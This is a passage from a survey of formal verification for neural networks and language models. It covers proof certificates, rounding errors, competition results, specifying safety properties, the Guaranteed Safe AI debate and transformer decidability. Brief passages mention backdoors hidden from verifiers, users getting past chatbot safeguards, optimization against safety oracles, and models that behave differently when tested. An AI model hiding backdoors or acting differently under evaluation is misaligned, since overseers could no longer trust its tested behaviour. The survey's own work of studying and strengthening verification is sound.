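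Bound tightening makes certificates harder to produce. A single run can tighten thousands of bounds, each derived from earlier ones, and saving every derivation would use too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers per variable, one for deriving its current lower bound directly from the original bounds and one for its upper bound. Some steps depend on the shape of the ReLU and don't follow from any linear equation. For example, if *f* = ReLU(*b*) and *f* is at most 5, then *b* is at most 5. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, along with the rule it uses, and the checker has a fixed list of permitted rules.

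### Checking real certificates

Isac and colleagues added all this to Marabou and ran it on 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou answered YES to 113 of them, with certificates containing more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed within 20 seconds that the leaf had no solution. All the YES answers were therefore correct, although parts of some certificates were faulty.

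Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original search. But these results make the method look slightly better than it is, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce evidence, and the certificates do not cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before searching.

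Marabou's own checker uses rounded arithmetic, as the verifier does. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents another checker that uses exact arithmetic throughout. It is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It was about 150 times slower than Marabou's checker, but took less than 40 minutes on each certificate tested. The paper proves some facts about the linear algebra involved, but does not yet prove that the whole checker is correct.

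Certificate size is a bigger obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues measured a certificate by its number of multiplier lists, one for each leaf and each lemma. Certificates for ACAS Xu averaged about 302,000 lists. Many of the lemmas were irrelevant, because the verifier had recorded them in case they were needed later. Their method works backwards from the contradiction at each leaf and keeps only the lemmas that the contradiction depends on.

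It then looks for lemmas that a leaf can do without. Suppose the largest value of the left side is −2, and without a certain lemma it would be −1. The result is still negative, so the lemma can go. With both steps, the averages changed as follows:

| | ACAS Xu, before | ACAS Xu, after | CORA, before | CORA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier lists | 302,021 | 52,890 | 49,202 | 8,820 |
| Time to verify | 266 s | 295 s | 1,278 s | 1,583 s |
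| Time to check | 66 s | 8 s | 1,633 s | 266 s |

CORA is a benchmark for the robustness of image classifiers, and the experiment used only its network for handwritten digits. Before the reduction, checking its certificates took longer than finding them. Smaller certificates also need less memory, which matters more than the time saved. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original method ran out on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing only the irrelevant lemmas prevented all of these failures and raised the number of YES answers from 82 to 107, though 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit.

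Another idea is to prove the property for a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, split the certificate into a proof that the smaller network has the property and a proof that this network is a relaxation of the original. Their method builds the smaller network by removing neurons with similar ranges and adding the range of their combined effect to the next layer. In the example, one could remove the ReLU and write *y* = *x*₂ + (a value between 0 and 1). This is enough to prove "*y* is at most 2", but to prove "*y* is at most 1" the verifier would have to put the ReLU back. Elboher and colleagues expected this method to produce much smaller certificates but left the experiments for later.

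### Rounding errors

Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round the result of each operation. This causes two problems, and certificates solve only one of them.

The first is that the verifier may make rounding errors. A search involves a huge number of operations on the same equations, and small errors can add up until a problem that has a solution seems to have none. The verifier then wrongly answers YES. A checker with exact arithmetic would reject the certificate, because the multipliers would not produce a negative number.

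The second problem is that the network also rounds when it runs, while most verifiers treat it as if it calculated exactly. Suppose a network adds 1,000,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 1,000,000,000. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a billion are 64 apart, so for any input between 0 and 1, the computer rounds the sum to a billion and outputs 0. A verifier could prove that an input of 1 gives an output of 1, and a checker using exact arithmetic would rightly accept the certificate, but the network would output 0 when run.

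People can exploit this difference. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard developed a way to search for inputs that make a network violate a property a verifier had proved for exact arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that no verifier can detect if it ignores rounding.

Rounding is hard to account for because the result depends on the order of operations. If the computer first combined the two constants in the example, they would cancel and leave the input intact. The standard file format for networks does not specify the order, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next. Networks that use only whole numbers avoid much of this problem, but they need different verification methods. An ordinary software verifier could also check the program code itself, but Cordeiro and colleagues find that neural network code is hard for these tools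 to handle because of its size and complexity.

### What the competition shows

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives a good picture of what verifiers can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven tools, and the 2026 edition had thirteen. A verifier called α,β-CROWN won both times. It pushes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and splits when they are too loose. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, including these:

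| Benchmark | Task | Weights and constants | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,528 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the queries, or 94%, with 1,982 YES answers and 1,182 NO answers. Reluplex-era solvers needed anything from seconds to days for an ACAS Xu query, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds.

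The size of a network is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify, however. Some of the VGG16 queries let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs with little room to switch phase. Much smaller networks can be harder. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that a researcher had trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries about them and left 5% unsettled. This kind of training also lowers accuracy. With changes of up to 8/255, the best of these networks classified only 58% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove at most 35% both correct and robust.

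Splitting makes a large difference to how many properties a tool can prove. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than the winner, but proved only 544 properties. It also ran without a graphics processor, which may account for some of the gap.

If one tool answers YES and another NO, the organizers run the network on the second tool's counterexample, and the NO counts as correct only if the counterexample is valid. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect. Agate had 955, which its author blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These figures also include NO answers with a missing counterexample, so they can't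 be used to tell how many properties a tool wrongly claimed to have proved.

Whether a counterexample is valid can depend on rounding. Earlier editions of the competition accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so YES and NO could both count as correct answers to the same query. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organizers don't penalize other tools for answering YES.

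A wrong YES goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this. Some queries in SoundnessBench have counterexamples deliberately hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into networks, much as described above, and its author knows in advance which formulas have a solution. These benchmarks can expose a faulty verifier, but they can't confirm its answer to a new query.

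That would take certificates, which the competition does not yet require. Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. The need is more obvious now that AI can write verifiers. Over two months, two researchers had Claude write the code for Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. None of its answers counted as incorrect, but accepting the 1,947 properties it proved means trusting a large program that nobody wrote by hand.

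The tools that can handle the largest networks do not produce certificates. Isac and colleagues' 2025 experiments included every competition benchmark on which Marabou ran reasonably well while producing certificates. The largest network in those benchmarks, the one for handwritten digits, has about 575,000 weights and constants, while VGG16 has 240 times as many.

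## Stating a property of a language model and recognising a violation

The engineers who designed ACAS Xu supplied properties to check. Language models have to meet requirements such as "truthful" and "harmless", which someone must turn into a specification before a verifier can start. Some requirements are much easier to specify than others, and the table lists them from easiest to hardest.

| Requirement | An exact version | What the exact version misses |
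|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | A parser accepts the response | Whether the content is any good |
| No forbidden string | No string on a list occurs in the response | Misspellings, translations, paraphrases |
| Same answer after rewording | The answer is the same for every prompt built from listed substitutions | All other rewordings |
| Secure code | The program has no flaw from a list, given a stated kind of attacker | Other flaws and other attackers |
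| Truthfulness | The answer agrees with a reference database | Everything the database leaves out or gets wrong |
| Harmlessness | A fixed classifier accepts the response | Whatever the classifier misjudges |

Requirements on syntax and forbidden strings are as exact as properties of a counter. A parser for JSON, a common data format, accepts or rejects any finite text, leaving no room for dispute. But meeting these requirements guarantees little. A model that always replies with an empty JSON object has valid syntax, and a model that never prints the password "sesame" can still reveal it by printing "s-e-s-a-m-e".

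*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to be equivalent to the original and free of certain classes of vulnerability, under stated assumptions about inputs and attackers. No algorithm can check these properties for every program, so the checker must sometimes return UNKNOWN. Treating UNKNOWN as a failure keeps the guarantee sound but rejects some secure programs.

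Truthfulness and harmlessness are much harder. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, such as who follows it and what else they are doing, and people disagree about the edge cases. One could instead require that a model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would take a reliable way of extracting the model's beliefs. Requiring that a model never lie raises a similar problem.

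### Rewording a prompt

The requirement that an answer stay the same when the prompt is reworded resembles the local robustness of image classifiers. Bollig mentions fairness as another property of this type that can be made exact. For example, a network that assigns credit should not take sensitive features into account. For a language model, one could swap the applicant's name in the prompt and require the same decision. Both properties compare two runs, so a counterexample is a pair of transcripts. If the answers are free text rather than "yes" or "no", the specification also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same.

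The main difficulty is defining "reworded". A transformer first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of often thousands of numbers. A verifier for image classifiers can be adapted to check that the answer stays the same when these numbers change by at most ε. But a prompt consists of tokens, and most lists of numbers close to a token's embedding aren't the embedding of any token.

Suppose a model that decides whether a review is favourable represents each word by two numbers: "good" is (1.0, 0.2), "bad" is (0.9, 0.1) and "excellent" is (0.6, 0.7). The distance from "good" to "bad" is about 0.14, and from "good" to "excellent" about 0.64. With ε = 0.1, the region around "good" contains no other word, so a YES covers no other prompt that anyone could type. With ε = 0.2, the region contains "bad", for which the answer should change, so the verifier returns NO even if the model works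 perfectly. Any region large enough to include "excellent" also includes "bad". Real embeddings can have the same problem, since words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar sentences. Rewording can also change the number or order of the tokens, as when "good" becomes "not bad at all", and no small change to the original embeddings produces that.

A list of permitted substitutions avoids the problem. If ten words in a prompt each have five permitted versions, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible prompts. The set is finite and exactly defined, and every member is a text someone could send. The person who writes the list must still judge whether the substitutions preserve the prompt's meaning, because "lender" can replace "bank" in a question about mortgages but not in one about rivers.

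### Oracles

When a requirement has no exact definition, the usual solution is to fix an *oracle*, a deterministic program that decides whether a response meets the requirement. The property "the oracle accepts every response" is then exact. The oracle can be a handwritten rule, a trained classifier, or a second language model acting as judge. A judge model qualifies only if its weights, instructions and method of choosing tokens are all fixed, since otherwise it could accept a response once and reject the same response later.

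An oracle may cause a false NO by rejecting a harmless response, or a false YES by accepting a harmful one. A person can spot a false NO by reading the transcript, but a false YES is harder to notice.

How much a YES is worth therefore depends on how often the oracle accepts bad responses. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle rejects a response, *b* the probability that a response is really bad, and *m* the share of bad responses that the oracle accepts. The bad responses it catches have probability (1 − *m*)*b*, which can't be more than *r*. Therefore

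*b* ≤ *r* / (1 − *m*).

If a verifier proves that *r* is at most one in a million and the oracle misses 10% of bad responses, then at most 1.11 responses in a million are bad. The oracle's misses seem to weaken the bound only slightly.

*m* has to be the share for this model and these prompts, but people usually measure it on a collection of labelled examples from elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model until the oracle never rejects anything it writes. The oracle then accepts any bad responses that remain, so *m* is 1 and the formula gives no bound, even if the oracle caught 90% of the bad examples in the collection. The same happens when an attacker looks for prompts whose bad responses get past the oracle. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, in which a stand-in for harm may track people's judgements well in normal situations but diverge from them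 once it becomes the target of optimization.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets is at level 2. Handwritten formal specifications of limited properties are at level 3, and a complete account of everything humans might want, in all contexts, is at level 7.

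### When a transcript is a counterexample

With a property and an oracle fixed, the transcript of a rejected response looks like an error trace. To be a counterexample, it also has to replay, so it must come with everything that determined the response:

- the model's exact weights
- the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions from the company that runs the model
- the sampling settings
- the *seed*, which is the number that starts the random number generator.

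The main sampling setting is the *temperature*. The program divides every score by it before applying softmax, so a low temperature favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so it doesn't need a seed.

A transcript copied from a public chatbot usually lacks most of this information. It may be strong evidence that something is wrong, and the company that holds the weights may be able to reproduce it. But outsiders can't check it, and the company may have replaced the model since.

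In principle, a complete record is easy to replay. At temperature 0, the checker runs the network on the prompt, confirms that the first token of the response has the highest score, appends that token to the prompt, and repeats this for each remaining token. On real hardware, this check can fail even when the record is accurate and complete.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

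The underlying cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. The errors can be large because many models use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 add up to 1.0078125 if the two small numbers are added first, and to 1 otherwise.

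The order of addition changes from one run to the next mainly because the size of the *batch* changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how many other people are using the server. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor can add up whole rows of numbers by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order. Another common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found this mostly irrelevant to running a language model, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

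Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by running four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one 7-billion-weight model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, and response length varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both variations disappeared on those problems, though small variations remained on other tests.

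Long responses vary most between runs because one changed token affects everything after it. Yuan and colleagues show two runs diverging at a single token. In one run, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" is ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. A typical sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose interval contains it. If the number is 0.48 in both runs and "know" comes first, the first run picks "know" and the second picks "have". Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility* for four models on NVIDIA and Huawei processors. The shifts were of similar size for every model, and were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but much smaller near 0 and 1. So a transcript is likely to replay if the model was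 nearly certain of every token, but may not if many of the choices were close.

One remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers of the serving program SGLang later cut the extra time from about 62% to 34%.

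Other measurements were less encouraging. *CoRun* (2026) found that fixed-order routines can reduce the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could slow down the others in its batch, by 56% in one test, and suggested that this may be why operators mostly keep repeatable modes for debugging and verification. By November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, had made responses independent of the batch while taking only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes.

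*Vosti* (2026) defines a system as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical scores at every position of the output. Besides batching, a server may vary whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses work from an earlier request that began the same way. *Vosti* varied such choices and found mismatched scores in the repeatable modes of both SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. The quick way to check a response is to feed the whole text through the network at once instead of generating it again token by token. *Vosti* also tested switching between these two ways of processing text, so its results bear directly on checking transcripts.

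So repeatability is an engineering problem with workable solutions, but the claim being refuted has to specify which system it is about. If it is about the network on one fixed setup, the transcript must be reproducible on that setup. If it is about a public service, where the batch varies, the batch is one of the system's inputs. A bad response that appears only when eleven other requests are in the batch is then a real violation, and the record has to include those requests. A YES would have to cover every batch the server might form, which is harder to prove.

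### Searches that find nothing

Developers look for bad transcripts by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Red-teaming can produce a counterexample, but finding none does not justify a YES, because testing establishes nothing about the prompts that nobody tried. A log of the search is not a certificate either, because a checker could use it to confirm only the results for the prompts in the log.

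Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in great detail over several months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Ordinary testing supports a statistical claim, as when a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, but the claim holds only if conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

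### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the most capable AI systems need a different kind of guarantee. Their proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof certificate, or at least a sound bound on the probability of a violation. The world model is needed because harm comes from the outputs' effects on the world, and without it a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs.

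Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticised the proposal in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that model weights are completely intractable to reason about, since even a small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Nora Ammann, who helped to run a British research programme based on the proposal, largely agreed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but did not think this counted against the proposal, because the guarantees are not about the weights. A *gatekeeper* checks the AI's outputs against the specification before they take effect, so the AI itself can be opaque.

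Hatfield-Dodds's more important objection is that this has only "moved around" the problem. Someone now has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann's reply quotes at length, similarly argued that a proof covers only a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers had verified that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson added that a useful model would need detailed data about the initial state of the world, and that any guarantees would at best cover short periods.

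Ammann replied that a world model needs to be sound but not exact, so a relaxation is enough. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting its exact value, and doesn't need complete initial data. A monitor can hand control to a simpler backup if it detects that the real system has left the range the model allows.

Ammann gives the example of a virus. Dickson had claimed that predicting its effects would take a simulation of the whole human body. Ammann would instead check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and call the virus safe only if none of these pairs could let it into a cell. Relaxations usually reject some acceptable cases, and this one would reject some useful gene therapies. The check still depends on predicting correctly how proteins bind, and it wouldn't catch a DNA sequence that codes for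 a toxin.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, the bound is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. Dickson is therefore right that guarantees weaken over time. Ammann answers that short guarantees can be enough. A verifier might only have to show repeatedly that the backup controller could still bring the system to safety if it took over within the next two steps. But the value of ε has to come from observation, because it cannot be derived from a proof about the model.

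Critics also doubt that any formal specification can capture what people mean by "safe". Ammann proposes specifying only the states a particular system must never enter, rather than everything people value. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, took this approach to machines that synthesize DNA. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on Ammann's post, that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. This replaces a vague property with membership of a list, which is easy to check, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe.

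The approach works only where such a list or boundary exists. Dickson wrote that nobody should expect a chatbot to come with a proof that it will never misinform anyone, and the two sides don't really disagree on this point. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety seems intractable. Ammann recommends it instead for problems such as running electrical grids and supply chains.

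Hatfield-Dodds was not satisfied, and replied under the same post that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the proposal is feasible, but cite an urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI to argue that it is important. He called the proposal vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair less than a year after the paper. His criticism of the argument for urgency, at least, is fair, because many of the dangers people worry about involve systems that talk to humans. The proposal's best answer for such systems is to limit what they can convey. If the AI has to prove that its solution is correct and unique, it can only give that solution or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This is a strong restriction, and few of the things people want from a language model have a unique correct answer.

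### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, launched it, and Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original aim was to demonstrate gatekeepers in real industries and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through them.

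That plan has changed a good deal. In November 2025, ARIA dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and that general models would probably soon acquire the skills this phase was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the phase to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient instead.

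The first applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme are in cybersecurity. The programme's page lists eight projects that share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In its funding call, ARIA asked for critical software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. AI would do much of the proving.

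This is very different from verifying a language model, because the specifications describe software, whose properties can be stated exactly, and the model only writes code and proofs for a checker to accept or reject. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supported using AI in this way, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of the AI itself. The programme also reflects his point about moving the problem. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, what people have to trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions, so part of the funding goes to tools that help people find gaps in them.

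## Whether transformers can be verified by algorithm, and at what cost

Some requirements on a language model, such as valid syntax, can be stated exactly. A decision procedure for them must also always halt with the right answer and be practical to run. For transformers, whether a procedure can meet these two demands depends on details that a user would never notice, such as how the network rounds numbers and encodes positions in a text.

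Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers at every position of the text. Attention scores the other positions, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer takes the weighted average of the numbers at those positions and passes the result through a small ReLU network. An average ignores order, so the model needs another way to represent each token's position. It can add a *positional encoding*, which is a list of numbers that depends on the position, or use a *mask*, which restricts the average at each position to earlier positions.

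Theorists often replace softmax with *hard attention*, which is easier to reason about because it puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. If several positions tie, *average-hard* attention averages them, while *unique-hard* attention picks the first or last.

### Does any text make it accept?

Most of the results concern transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. A language model that always picks the most probable token is one of these if, for example, we count a prompt as accepted when the reply begins with "yes". The basic question is whether a given transformer accepts any text at all.

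*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows how a safety check reduces to this question. Suppose a transformer should accept a message only if a value immediately follows each key. We can build a second transformer that accepts a message when the first accepts it and some key has no value immediately after it. Any message the second transformer accepts is a counterexample. If it accepts none, the answer to the safety check is YES.

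Verifying arbitrary properties of a transformer is at least as hard as deciding whether it accepts any input, because "this transformer accepts nothing" is itself one of those properties.

### A transformer that checks a puzzle

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every transformer in a class with average-hard attention and positional encodings that grow without limit. Their proof uses a puzzle with a finite set of tile types. Rules state which types may be neighbours horizontally and vertically. The player has to fill a triangle of any size that starts with one given tile and ends with another. Written out as a text with one token per tile, the triangle has these positions:

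```
row 0:   1
row 1:   2   3
row 2:   4   5   6
row 3:   7   8   9   10
```

No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether it has a solution, because the tiles can record a run of any program. Each row holds the program's memory after one more step, the rules make each row follow from the one above it, and the final tile fits only if the program halts. Such an algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

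Checking a finished triangle is much easier, and a four-layer transformer can do it. The positional encoding supplies each position's number *k* and the sum 1 + 2 + … + *k*, from which the first two layers compute the row and column. In the third layer, three attention operations fetch the tile before, the tile after and the tile below. For position *k* in row *i*, the tile below is at *k* + *i* + 1, so position 5 attends to position 8. A ReLU network then checks the rules at each position, and the fourth layer detects whether any check failed. This transformer accepts exactly the solutions of the puzzle, so whether it accepts any input is also undecidable.

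The proof still works if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, because it requires no numbers larger than a fixed power of that length. But the precision must keep growing as the text gets longer, which real hardware doesn't provide.

### Limiting the length or the precision

If texts can have at most *n* tokens, an algorithm can try them all to find out whether a transformer accepts any. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that the difficulty of this bounded question depends on how *n* is written. If it is written as *n* separate marks, the question is NP-complete for transformers at least as expressive as those in the puzzle proof. An accepted text then has no more tokens than the limit has marks, so it is short evidence that one run of the transformer can check.

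When the limit is written in ordinary digits, the evidence can be exponentially longer than the question, since a limit of a million takes only seven digits to write. The problem is then complete for NEXPTIME, a class like NP except that the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

The first way of measuring is more sensible for real language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window, and a model with billions of weights is much longer than any text that fits in that window. Its counterexamples are therefore short compared with the model, as they are for ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs.

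Limited precision also makes the question decidable, even for texts of any length. For example, repeatedly adding 1 in BF16 never gets past 256, because BF16 cannot represent 257 and rounds it back down. A network that counts this way cannot distinguish 300 occurrences of a word from 3,000. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that if a transformer uses a fixed number of bits throughout and its positional encoding eventually repeats, any sufficiently long accepted text contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the result. So if the transformer accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, which puts the question in NEXPTIME.

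With arbitrary positional encodings in fixed-width arithmetic, the question is still decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NEXPTIME. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas no one has proved this for NP-complete problems.

### Counterexamples too long to write down

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, studied unique-hard attention with masks and no positional encodings. One of their examples is a text made of numbered blocks:

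0000*a*#0001*b*#0010*c*# … #1111*b*#

The program they describe accepts such a text only if the numbers run from 0000 to 1111 and the letters obey rules about which may follow which. At each # it finds the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. Every accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. With *N*-bit numbers there are 2^*N* blocks, but the transformer checking the text grows only polynomially with *N*. For 20-bit numbers, an accepted text has more than a million blocks.

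They then repeat the count many times, and each pass from 0 to 2^*N* − 1 forms one row of a table. The transformer can find the cell above any block by looking up the most recent earlier block with the same number, so it can check a tiling that is 2^*N* tiles wide. Such a tiling can record a run of a program that uses 2^*N* bits of memory, with one row for each step. A program that counts through every value of those bits takes at least 2 to the power 2^*N* steps. For *N* = 8, that is about 10⁷⁷ rows.

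The basic question for these transformers is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. Both problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and under standard assumptions they have no exponential-time algorithm either.

The main advantage of a counterexample is that anyone can replay it, but a fairly small transformer may violate a property only on texts with more tokens than anyone could store. A verifier can still answer NO in such cases. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into an exponentially long formula of temporal logic, and an algorithm can determine whether the formula has a solution without writing the solution out. The user then has no text to run and, as with a YES, has to trust the verifier or check some record of its reasoning.

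### Why the bounds differ, and which apply to softmax

Two of these results seem to conflict. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange put fixed-width transformers with repeating positional encodings in NEXPTIME, with accepted texts of at most exponential length. Bergsträßer and colleagues get doubly exponential lengths, and their hardness proof works even if every number is an integer with a fixed number of bits.

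The two models handle order differently. In the first, attention has no mask and averages over ties, so its only information about order comes from a positional encoding that eventually repeats. In the second, attention can always pick out the latest match before a given position, however far back it is and however few bits the numbers have. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the complexity of the question drops to NEXPTIME if ties go to the earliest match instead. The question is decidable in their model because only finitely many different numbers can occur in its computations.

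Real language models use softmax, which the puzzle proof did not cover. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the question is also undecidable for softmax transformers with two attention layers, even without positional encodings or masks. If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every position the same weight, so one layer can compute each token's share of the text, and two such layers can multiply.

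A text with 2 *a*'s, 3 *b*'s, 6 *c*'s and an end marker has 12 tokens. The first layer computes the share of *b*'s, 3/12, at every position. The ReLU network keeps this number at the *a*'s and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The second layer then averages over the text, which gives 2/12 × 3/12 = 6/144. Doing the same with the *c*'s and the end marker gives 6/12 × 1/12, which is also 6/144. The two results are equal exactly when the number of *a*'s times the number of *b*'s equals the number of *c*'s.

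In this way, transformers can test whether a text's token counts solve a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. For example, some transformer accepts a text exactly when its counts *x*, *y* and *z* of the tokens *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³ + 42. The first solution, found in 2019, has 17-digit numbers, so the corresponding text is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ tokens long.

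These counts have to be exact. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) locates the boundary more precisely using C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often a condition has held so far in a text. Transformers that round everything except the calculations inside attention can recognize exactly what C-RASP programs can, and the basic question is undecidable for both. If the transformer also rounds inside attention, the shortest text it accepts is at most exponentially long in the transformer's size. The doubly exponential lengths therefore do not occur in this kind of softmax model, which cannot in general pick out the latest match.

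| Kind of transformer | Basic question | Shortest accepted text, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Average-hard attention, positional encodings that grow without limit | Undecidable | No computable limit |
| Softmax, exact calculation inside attention | Undecidable | No computable limit |
| Unique-hard attention with masks | EXPSPACE-complete | Up to doubly exponential |
| Softmax, rounding everywhere, no positional encoding or a repeating one | In NEXPTIME | Up to exponential |
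| Any of these, at most *n* tokens | In NP if *n* counts towards the size | At most *n* tokens |

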